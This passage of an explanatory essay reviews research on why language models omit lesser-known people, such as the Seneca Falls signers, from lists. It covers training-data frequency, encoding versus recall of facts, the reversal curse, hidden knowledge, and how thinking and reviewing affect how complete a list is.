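For people alone, the 32B model's correlation was 0.837, but it was 0.602 among the 200 most-mentioned people and 0.137 among the 200 least-mentioned. As with page views, the sampling inflates the overall correlation. With 200 people, a correlation must reach about 0.139 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so 0.137 is hard to distinguish from no correlation.

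A supporter of the training-data view can reply that the view predicts this result, since a model whose training data rarely mention two people has little basis for ranking them. That is fair, but it means the result isn't strong evidence either. The study also didn't measure omissions, because it asked models to judge popularity and never asked them who took part in an event. A model could correctly rank Experience Gibbs as obscure and still have encoded that she signed the declaration.

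### Which people models recognize

Tests of what models can say about particular people address the question more directly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gave models 1,400 factual questions, including 345 about computer scientists. These asked for a scientist's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model got full credit only if it had the area right and named something that Li could verify. Across 140 models, scientists with more citations tended to be recognized more often, with a rank correlation of 0.575.

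| Citations | Scientists | Average recognition | Recognized by more than half of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% | 10% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% | 37% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% | 61% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% | 69% |

Citations seem to limit how high a scientist's recognition rate can be more than they determine the rate itself. No scientist with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 were below 25%. Some of these highly cited scientists had inflated counts because the citation database had credited them with papers by namesakes in other fields. After accounting for citations, scientists with common East Asian names had a recognition rate of 22.6%, compared with 44.6% for those with distinctive names.

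According to Li, the remaining differences arise because some work generates much more text that names its author. Every model recognized Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations but created FlashAttention, a widely used method for making language models run faster. This fits the training-data view well, although Li could not count how often each name appears in the training data.

Li also asked models about institutions, bridges and other places. For the best-known ones, models gave the right name 72.8% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47.3% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were 29.9% and 25.9%. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but seldom includes its opening year. Similarly, thousands of mentions of a suffragist's later career may not teach a model that she was at Seneca Falls.

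Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, ran a wider test of recognition, covering 36 models and 4,685 people, tools, companies and other subjects. They gave each model a name and a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asked it about the subject. Another model checked whether the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the description. They call the resulting score NameRank. Most of the people are living, as in Li's earlier study. Li led both projects, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

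Wikipedia page views predicted recognition well for celebrities, with correlations of 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but poorly for computer science professors (0.11) and lesser-known researchers (0.05). About two-thirds of the subjects could not be matched to a Wikipedia article. This makes page views a poor stand-in for exposure, but it isn't evidence against the claim that exposure matters. Li and Shi think the amount of English text about a person explains much of the difference in recognition. Models recognized professors at MIT and Berkeley more often than similarly cited professors at San Diego and Irvine.

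NameRank also covers 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, which are closer to historical material. Average recognition was 61% for the least-viewed tenth of events and 95% for the most-viewed tenth. Peak page views mattered more than how long interest lasted. But a model that recognizes an event may still fail to identify who took part in it.

The closest parallel to the Seneca Falls signers is a group of people whose names appear mainly in long author lists. Models recognized 9% of the people listed as authors on OpenAI's GPT-5 report and 10% of those on DeepSeek's V3 report, compared with 40% of ordinary researchers. Li and Shi then compared models whose training data ended before each report came out with models whose data ended afterwards. The earlier models recognized 5% of the GPT-5 authors and the later ones 4%. For the DeepSeek authors, recognition rose from 1% to 12%, compared with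 a rise of 35 percentage points for people who were already well documented. Li and Shi conclude that recognizing a person is different from having ingested text that names them.

That supports the idea that one appearance in a list is not enough for a model to learn about someone. But it is weak evidence about whether models remember the list itself, because the prompt gave all the GPT-5 authors the same description and a model got no credit for repeating it. A model that had memorized the whole list, but knew nothing else about the people on it, would have scored zero. An answer about Rhoda Palmer, however, needs the fact that she was on a list.

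Li and Shi's data also give reason for caution about popularity judgments like those from OLMo. Li and Shi showed three models pairs of names and asked each model which person it knew more about. The models tended to choose the name that more of the 36 models recognized, but their choices had almost no correlation with how well each model had itself described the people it recognized. Those descriptions are a noisy measure of knowledge, so the true correlation may be higher. Even so, a model's ranking of people by fame is a poor guide to what it has stored about each of them.

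### Why size matters for rare facts

A model's parameters can store a limited amount of information. Li cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A model can solve an arithmetic problem using general rules, but it has to store the names of the people who signed a particular document because it can't derive them from rules.

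Limited capacity alone can't explain why a model leaves out the signers. Suppose identifying each signer took 30 bits, which is enough to distinguish a billion people. All 100 signers would then take 3,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 1,500 parameters in a model with billions. But facts about the signers compete for space with everything else in the training text, and training reinforces frequent facts more.

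Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, suggest how this competition might work. A model stores each fact as a direction in a space with a large but limited number of dimensions. Because there are more facts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and retrieving one fact brings some interference from others. In a space with N dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N. The model can retrieve a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. The signal grows with how often the training text repeats the fact. Multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 cuts the interference to a tenth, so the model can retrieve facts with weaker signals.

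To test this, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. A program checked the references against databases and scored their accuracy. Smith and colleagues then fitted the scores to this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants estimated from the data. Model size and the number of works explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. In the middle of the range, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to a Llama model's score, and ten times as many works added about 0.08. On those figures, a Llama model a little over twice as large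 could score about as well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

That trade-off may be too optimistic when applied to people. The models chose which works to cite, so they could pick the best-known ones even on an obscure topic, but they have no such choice when asked who signed a declaration. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with the interference account but don't rule out other explanations.

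If the account is right, the distinction between a fact the model never learned and one it can't recall becomes less clear. The model may have stored Palmer's signature too weakly to recall it in response to a general question, but a more specific cue might still work.

### Would larger models and more text close the gap?

The training-data view predicts that larger models will leave out fewer obscure people. But Kandpal and colleagues, extrapolating from BLOOM's results, estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents.

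Progress since then has been much faster than that estimate suggests. Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, which the view would predict if facts simply take up space. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of Li's questions correctly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, but Li estimates it at about 5 trillion parameters, with a wide margin of error.

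Increasing a model's size helps with some obscure facts more than others. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 7 points in the easiest tier, where most models already did well, 30 in the fourth, 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. Li assigned the tiers by checking which of six increasingly capable models could answer each question, and that method produces some of this pattern. But Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much smaller models, where extra size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and did little for rarer ones. As models grow, the gap between famous and moderately obscure people could therefore widen before it narrows, and the most obscure would be the last to benefit.

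A larger model can also score worse if it declines to answer more often. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to refusals. Thinking can raise scores without any change in model size. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 16.5% to 46.4% on the sixth tier, which is hard to explain if the model had never stored those facts.

The view also implies that more text about neglected people would help. Collecting more of the web probably wouldn't, because the same subjects are rare in different collections. When Kandpal and colleagues compared five sets of training text, the rank correlations between the sets' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The new text would have to be about the neglected people and connect them with what they did.

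In the experiments for *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training existing models on documents containing updated facts. The models learned little or nothing about subjects that had been rare in their original training data, and there were some facts about these subjects that no model ever learned. Even for common subjects, the gains soon faded. These results suggest that training a finished model on a few new pages about Palmer would not teach it much about her, though including the text in the training data from the start might work better.

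## The view that the facts are stored but not recalled

A model that leaves Rhoda Palmer out of an answer may still have stored the fact that she signed. It might have produced her name in response to another question, in a longer passage or after some thinking. If so, better ways of retrieving what models already store would help more than bigger models or more training text. The evidence for this view comes from questions with one short answer, on topics from pop groups to bus manufacturers, rather than from lists of historical actors.

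### Separate tests for storage and recall

An ordinary quiz can't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it can't recall, because both lead to a wrong answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a question set designed to tell the two apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to remove unsuitable ones. The researchers put every question to 13 models eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

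One page describes Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the page's text up to Paterson's name and had the model continue it. They also gave it the same text followed by a question about the bassist, since models trained to chat don't always continue a passage as expected. They turned thinking off in both tasks so that the model couldn't work out the name by reasoning. A model passed a task if it gave more correct answers than incorrect ones, and passing either task counted as encoding the fact.

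The researchers tested a model's knowledge by asking it four questions without the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, asked which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians, and two reverse questions asked which band Paterson formed with them. The answer to a direct question comes second in the source text, while the answer to a reverse question comes first. The researchers counted a fact as known only if the model passed all four questions.

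Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for each model. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes the fact nor gets it right. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't get it right even with thinking. Two more profiles cover encoded facts that the model recalls directly and those it recalls only with thinking. The last covers the few facts that the model gets right with thinking despite failing the encoding test, perhaps by working them out from other facts.

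| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Known without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

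The strongest models had encoded nearly everything in the set, and most of their remaining errors were recall failures. The larger of the two Gemma models had far fewer encoding failures than the smaller one but more than twice as many recall failures, so when asked, it couldn't produce some of the facts it had gained.

The test for knowledge is stricter than the test for encoding, requiring four passes out of four rather than one out of two. Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact even once is evidence of storage, whereas real knowledge should hold up when the wording or direction of the question changes. That is reasonable, but the stricter test makes recall look worse than it would to someone who asks a single question. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but both direct questions for 82.9%.

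The encoding test also gives the model a lot of help. The passage about Love and Money supplies the year, the city and three of the four founders before the model has to name the fourth. Calderon and colleagues screened out names that a model could easily guess, but a supporter of the training-data view can still object that a fact is only weakly stored if it takes a hundred words of prompting to produce. The results would also be much the same under Smith and colleagues' interference account, in which a faint signal gets lost among overlapping facts.

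### Popular and rare facts

To see whether models fail to store rare facts or fail to recall them, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

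Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and recalled without thinking, about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so nearly all of the difference arises at recall.

The same pattern held for the other leading models, but not for the three smallest Gemma models, where encoding accounted for much more of the gap. The exception helps reconcile the result with earlier work on trivia questions. The Kandpal and PopQA studies tested models much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, which may well have lacked the rare facts. The studies measured only accuracy, so they couldn't have shown a shift from facts that were missing to facts that were stored but not recalled.

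Exposure could still matter despite this result. The obvious explanation for why models recall rare facts less well is that the training text mentions them less often and in fewer contexts. If so, more text about neglected people could help even when a model has already encoded the basic facts about them, by giving it more cues for recalling their names.

### The reversal curse

A model might fail to recall a fact because the question reverses the order in which the model learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A. For example, a model trained only on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be able to say who Tereshkova was but not name the first woman in space.

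Berglund and colleagues showed this by training GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote 30 versions of each fact but kept the name and the description in the same order. When the training text gave the description first, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of prompts that contained the description. When the text gave the name first, the model never supplied the right name, and gave it no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, other model families and a bigger set of facts made no difference. But models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt, so they can make the inference, and the problem lies in what they retain from training.

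A similar gap appears with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right name 79% of the time. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right, they then asked it to name the parent's child, and it succeeded only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. A simple preference for famous names can't explain that failure, because the model failed to produce the famous name. Training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 reluctant to answer, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

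Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with more control over the training text. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and workplace. With enough variety in the wording, the models could answer questions about a named person almost perfectly. When asked to name the person from the details, they scored close to zero, whatever the model's size or training method. They succeeded only if the training text had also put the details before the name.

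This matters for historical questions because biographies tend to name a person first and then say what she did. An obituary of a signer gives her name and then mentions, perhaps several paragraphs later, that she was at Seneca Falls. The question "Who signed the Declaration of Sentiments?" reverses that order by giving the event and asking for the names. If the reversal curse applies, a model could describe a signer correctly when given her name and still leave her out of a list of signers.

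That step is an inference, since none of these experiments asked about participants in an event. Whether it holds also depends on how the training text introduces each person. A web page that reproduces the list of signers names the event first and the people afterwards, in the same order as the question. The curse would most affect the recall of people whose part in an event appears mainly in texts about them, such as family histories and local obituaries.

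This reversal failure probably affects famous people less. Many texts about Elizabeth Cady Stanton start with her, and many others start with the convention and then name her, so a model sees both orders. For an obscure person, it may see only one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of text because of Zipf's law, the statistical pattern behind the long tail. They propose training on each text a second time in reverse order, with names kept intact.

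### Recognizing a name without producing it

The reversal curse was much milder in WikiProfile than in the experiments with invented people. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. The gap may have been so small because facts on Wikipedia usually appear elsewhere on the web too, often in the other order.

Calderon and colleagues also made each question multiple choice, with three plausible wrong answers. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. So the models could pick out answers they had failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

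An earlier experiment suggests a different reading. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on the same kind of invented celebrities. After training on name-first sentences, the models almost never produced the right name from a description, scoring 0.3% to 3.9%, but they picked it from four options 65% to 78% of the time. When the training text put the description first, models that could produce the right name for 85% to 94% of descriptions did little better than chance at picking it from four options.

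Lin and colleagues attribute this to how models use names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always started from a name in the question or the options. A model trained on text that gives the name first can answer a reverse question by taking each option in turn, recalling that person's description and checking whether it matches. Success on multiple choice would then show that the model has stored a link from the person to the deed, but not one from the deed to the person.

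Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found further evidence that the two directions are separate. They used training methods known to reduce the reversal curse, which hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. The methods worked only if the training sometimes hid the name that the reverse question would ask for. Otherwise, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts where the researchers could run this test. Even in the successful models, the internal patterns for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if the model stored the two directions separately. This comparison used small models and averages over only 20 facts, and it would have missed any complicated link between the two directions.

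If ordinary models work the same way, whether a failure is one of encoding or recall depends partly on how the terms are defined. A model trained only on Palmer's biography has stored the fact that she signed the declaration, so its failure to name her counts as a recall failure. But it may never have stored the link from the declaration to Palmer, so the failure could also be called one of encoding. Better prompting can't retrieve a link that was never stored, but training on text that starts from the event could create one.

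### Answers that a model favors but doesn't give

Multiple choice is not the only way to look for facts that a model stores but doesn't state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked inside the model for what they call hidden knowledge. They start from the idea that a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given way of scoring answers,

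K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher when the scores come from its internal activity than when they come from any of its outputs. For the internal scores, the researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from this activity whether an answer was right. For the external scores, they used the probability that the model would give an answer, or the probability that it would call the answer true when asked.

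When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, probably because BMW has an engine with the same code. The possible answers were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, for a K of 1.

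Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal scores beat the best external ones by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those 1,000 attempts. Asking the same question repeatedly would therefore not bring out every name a model has stored.

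Ranking the right answer first is still easier than coming up with it. A classifier that rejects every wrong candidate will rank the right one first by elimination, even if the model holds little information about the right one. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions covered only spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) brought out such answers more simply, by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Random first tokens lowered accuracy. Even the largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, corrected 40% to 50% of their errors when given the cue.

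Supplying the first token can also help a model guess the answer. Given that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", a model may guess Paris without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared each correct start with an incorrect one of the same type to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. This shows some stored knowledge, but many correct answers could still be guesses. Models also usually continued the correct start with less confidence than their preferred wrong start, so a model can't find the answer simply by trying many starts and keeping the one it continues most confidently.

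Such a cue might help more with some names than with others. "Rhoda" would narrow down the signers of the declaration a great deal, but "Mary" would still fit several.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking can help a model find its own cues. In WikiProfile, thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts, to about 83%, and by 11.3 points for popular ones, to about 96%. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

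Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If thinking mainly helped models to guess or work out answers, the difference would probably be smaller. Calderon and colleagues also checked whether thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that one of eight is right by luck. Thinking made the Gemini and GPT-5 models correct more consistently, which luck can't explain. Consistency fell in most of the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking and were only instructed to reason first. The benefit may therefore depend on how developers train a model.

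Thinking helps models answer questions like who played bass in a band, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why this happens in Gemini 2.5 Flash and found two mechanisms. One is that generating more tokens gives the model more computation before it has to answer, regardless of their content. When the researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." had a smaller effect, and very long repetitions made results worse.

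Their example concerns a historical figure, Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model gave 2019 as the year she entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its thinking contained no new facts about her. The meaningless repetition also produced the correct year.

The other mechanism is that the model recalls related facts that lead to the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking turned off. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that disclosed the answer, and gave it the rest with thinking turned off. It again answered correctly, while filler text of the same length didn't help. Across both question sets, short lists of such facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

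A model might recall lesser-known participants in an event in the same way, starting with the organizers and moving on to their relatives and neighbors. This is a guess, and recalling people this way is risky because the intermediate facts can be false. A model that wrongly recalled Susan B. Anthony at Seneca Falls, for example, might go on to add her associates. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each stretch of thinking. On one set of questions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

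Thinking also has limits. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues that reasoning doesn't by itself guarantee that a model can answer a question that reverses the order in which it learned a fact. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still failed on more than a tenth of the facts in WikiProfile. Separate tests are needed to find out whether extra thinking lengthens open-ended answers.

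### From Wikipedia facts to lists of people

WikiProfile probably overestimates how often models encode facts about obscure historical figures. Even its rare facts come from Wikipedia pages, though rarely viewed ones, and developers tend to favor Wikipedia when they choose training text. The sample excludes a signer who has no article and whose name survives only in a list and perhaps a census record. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent and warn that the results may not carry over to other sources. The finding that Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of rare facts is therefore weak evidence about Palmer.

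On the other hand, recall may be worse for lists than this set suggests, because every question had to have exactly one correct answer. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" was unsuitable because several films could have premiered there, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also had to name its director. The same rule would exclude "Who signed the Declaration of Sentiments?" It might allow "Which woman at Seneca Falls lived to see the 1920 amendment?", because the only answer is Charlotte Woodward. But that question includes a detail that points to her, which the ordinary question about signers doesn't.

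A closer test would take people from a complete list of participants and check each one separately. A researcher could give a model the text of a source up to a signer's name, then ask what that signer did in 1848, and finally ask who signed. A model that passed the first two steps for Palmer but left her out at the third would have stored the fact without recalling it when asked about the event. Even then, recall might not be the only problem, because listing the signers requires many names in a row, and the model could stop before reaching hers.

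## The view that models pick famous names and stop too soon

A model may be able to recall that Rhoda Palmer signed the declaration, yet finish its list before reaching her. On this view, models leave people out because they start with the most probable names, which tend to be famous, and stop while many others remain. Most of the evidence comes from word lists and trivia questions. The main exceptions are an experiment with lists of US presidents and a study that includes history questions, such as one about explorers.

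To write a list, a model repeatedly chooses what to name next and whether to stop. Chen and colleagues express the probability of a whole list as

p(e₁, …, eₖ | question) = p(stop | question, e₁, …, eₖ) × ∏ p(eᵢ | question, e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁)

Here e₁ to eₖ are the items in order. The symbol ∏ multiplies together the chances of choosing each one.

Even a small chance of stopping after each name can make a long list unlikely. If a model had a 10% chance of stopping after every name, its lists would average ten names, and it would reach a hundredth name about once in 34,000 attempts. The chance of stopping after each name would have to be about 0.7% for the model to have an even chance of getting that far.

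If a model named every signer, it wouldn't matter that Stanton came first and Palmer last. But when a model prefers famous names, it puts less famous people near the end of the list, and the earlier it stops, the more of them it leaves out.

### Listing is harder than judging

Chen and colleagues designed a test in which a model doesn't need to remember any facts. Each of the 240 tasks gave the model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In one version, the model listed every word that fit the rule, and in the other it judged the words one at a time.

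They scored both versions with F1, which combines precision and coverage. For an answer A and a reference set R,

F1 = 2|A ∩ R| / (|A| + |R|)

The invented answer about Seneca Falls has eight names, seven of them correct, and the reference set has 100. Its F1 is therefore 14/108, or 0.13, out of a maximum of 1, which requires a complete list with no errors.

| Qwen2.5 model | F1 for judging | F1 for listing | Gap |
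|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.340 |
| 7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.252 |
| 14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.286 |
| 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |

Larger models did better at both judging and listing, but a gap between the two remained. The gap also appeared with numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime", where models scored 0.94 to 1.00 at judging and 0.66 to 0.79 at listing. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.932 for judging words and 0.673 for listing them, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.961 and 0.881.

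Models can therefore get a list wrong even when they are given every candidate. But two further experiments suggest that stopping too soon is not the main reason. In one, the model filled in a form with a checkbox for every word, so it did not have to decide when to stop. Its F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the model's size, but was still 0.23 to 0.30 below its score for judging.

The other experiment tested whether training after pretraining teaches models to be brief. The researchers compared a 7B model that had only been pretrained with a version trained further to follow instructions. Given the same prompt, both scored 0.38. On average, 4.9 words fit the rule, but the first model listed 8.5 and the second listed 6.8, and both still missed many of the right words.

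These lists are a poor guide to what happens with a hundred signers, because a five-word list gives a model little chance to stop early. Chen and colleagues set a harder and somewhat closer task, in which models had to come up with every word with a given meaning themselves. The reference set was WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. Coverage rose from 23% for the 3B model to 58% for the 72B model. The 72B model's precision was only 13%, so it must have listed many more words than WordNet does, though some of the extra words were probably synonyms that WordNet lacks. Here too, the models missed right answers even though their lists weren't short.

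### Omissions that survive a review

If a model is better at judging answers than listing them, it might be able to repair a list by reviewing it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 240 lists of synonyms, each in three versions. One was complete, one had two wrong words added, and one had two correct words removed. The reviewing model could add or delete words.

The 7B model caught 71% of the planted wrong words and 10% of the planted omissions. The 14B model caught 86% and 15%. The 72B model caught 86% and 37.5%, but it caught more omissions by adding far more words. It added an average of 5.5 unsupported words to lists that were already complete, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 for the smaller models.

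A reviewer that edits every list will catch some errors by luck, so in a second test, with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, the researchers subtracted the rate at which it made the same kind of edit to correct lists. They used both synonyms and the rule-based word lists, where the reviewer could see all 15 candidates.

| List | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to correct lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
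| Words that fit a rule | Wrong word added | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 points |
| Words that fit a rule | Right word removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 points |
| Synonyms | Wrong word added | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 points |
| Synonyms | Right word removed | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 points |

The 9.2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 19.7, so it could be zero. The correction may be too harsh on omissions, because adding any word to a correct list is easier than finding the exact word missing from an incomplete one. But even without the correction, the reviewer caught more wrong words than missing ones.

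A model reviewing the answer about Seneca Falls would therefore be more likely to remove Susan B. Anthony than to add Rhoda Palmer. A review that only deletes names can raise precision but not coverage.

Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school testing system where models wrote and then reviewed the answer keys for 43,227 scored items. An automated grader classified 316 errors in the keys as missing answers and 33 as wrong answers. Over successive rounds of review, wrong answers became less common and missing ones more common. But the grader was unreliable. When the researchers reran it on fill-in-the-blank items it had failed, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time, so the roughly ten-to-one ratio is at best a sign of which error is more common.

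Asking repeatedly didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers pooled ten answers to the same question, the combined list covered at most 55% of the reference set. They then had the same model check each candidate, but the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

### When thinking closes the gap

With thinking turned on, GPT-5.1's F1 for listing words rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.881 to 0.964. Both were then close to their scores for judging. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models being able to apply the rule to each word in turn before answering. Models could also turn the rule into a short computer program, and even the 3B model's programs produced lists with an F1 of 0.999.

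Such a rule probably can't define who took part in an event. Nothing about the name Rhoda Palmer, for example, shows whether she signed the Declaration of Sentiments. A model has to come up with each name and recall separately whether that person signed. Lists of kings or presidents are easier because, unlike the signers, rulers follow one another, so a missing name leaves a gap in the dates.

Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer who knows how many items a list should contain can tell that it is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Similarly, a model that recalled the figure of 100 signers could detect that eight names were too few, but it would still have to find the others.

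Thinking helped less reliably when the prompt contained no rule the model could apply directly. In one experiment, models wrote tests that were supposed to accept every correct version of a computer program. Thinking raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.650 to 0.864, but GPT-5.1's fell from 0.558 to 0.477, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers did not try thinking on the synonym lists, which resemble a list of signers more than the tests do.

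### Presidents missing from a supplied list

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found a similar failure with historical figures. They gave GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of between 2 and 43 US presidents and asked it to put them in order. They used only presidents whose starting year the model had already given correctly in a separate question, and they excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive.

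In 42 of 200 trials, GPT-4.1 left out at least one name, although every name was in the prompt. This never happened with lists of ten or fewer names, but it happened in 11 of the 20 trials with 25 names and 11 of the 20 with 30. The model left out James K. Polk 11 times, Andrew Jackson and Zachary Taylor ten times each, and Andrew Johnson nine times. In 64 trials, it added presidents who were not on the list, most often Barack Obama (18 times) and Joe Biden (17 times).

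Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman note that Polk is fairly obscure and that recent presidents are more salient. But fame doesn't explain the whole pattern. The model left out Jackson, one of the best-known presidents of the nineteenth century, and it left out Theodore Roosevelt five times. Millard Fillmore and Franklin Pierce are hardly famous, yet neither is among the nine presidents it left out most often.

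The researchers also suggest that the model falls back on the full sequence of presidents it learned in training. That would explain why it left out names in only one of the 20 trials that used all 43 presidents. It would also explain why the model sometimes went on too long, adding Obama and Biden, who come at the end of the sequence.

In another task, GPT-4.1 had to pick the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia from the full list and then sort them. This is closer to a question about who took part in something, because the model must decide who meets a condition. It never selected the right 15 people in 100 trials. It left out Woodrow Wilson 28 times and wrongly included Fillmore and James Buchanan every time. The researchers had confirmed that the model knew when each president took office, but they had not checked whether it knew where each was born, so some of these errors may reflect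 missing knowledge.

GPT-5 with medium or high thinking ordered every list correctly. Thinking may work well here because the model can check its answer against the names in the prompt, which it can't do when a reader asks who signed a declaration.

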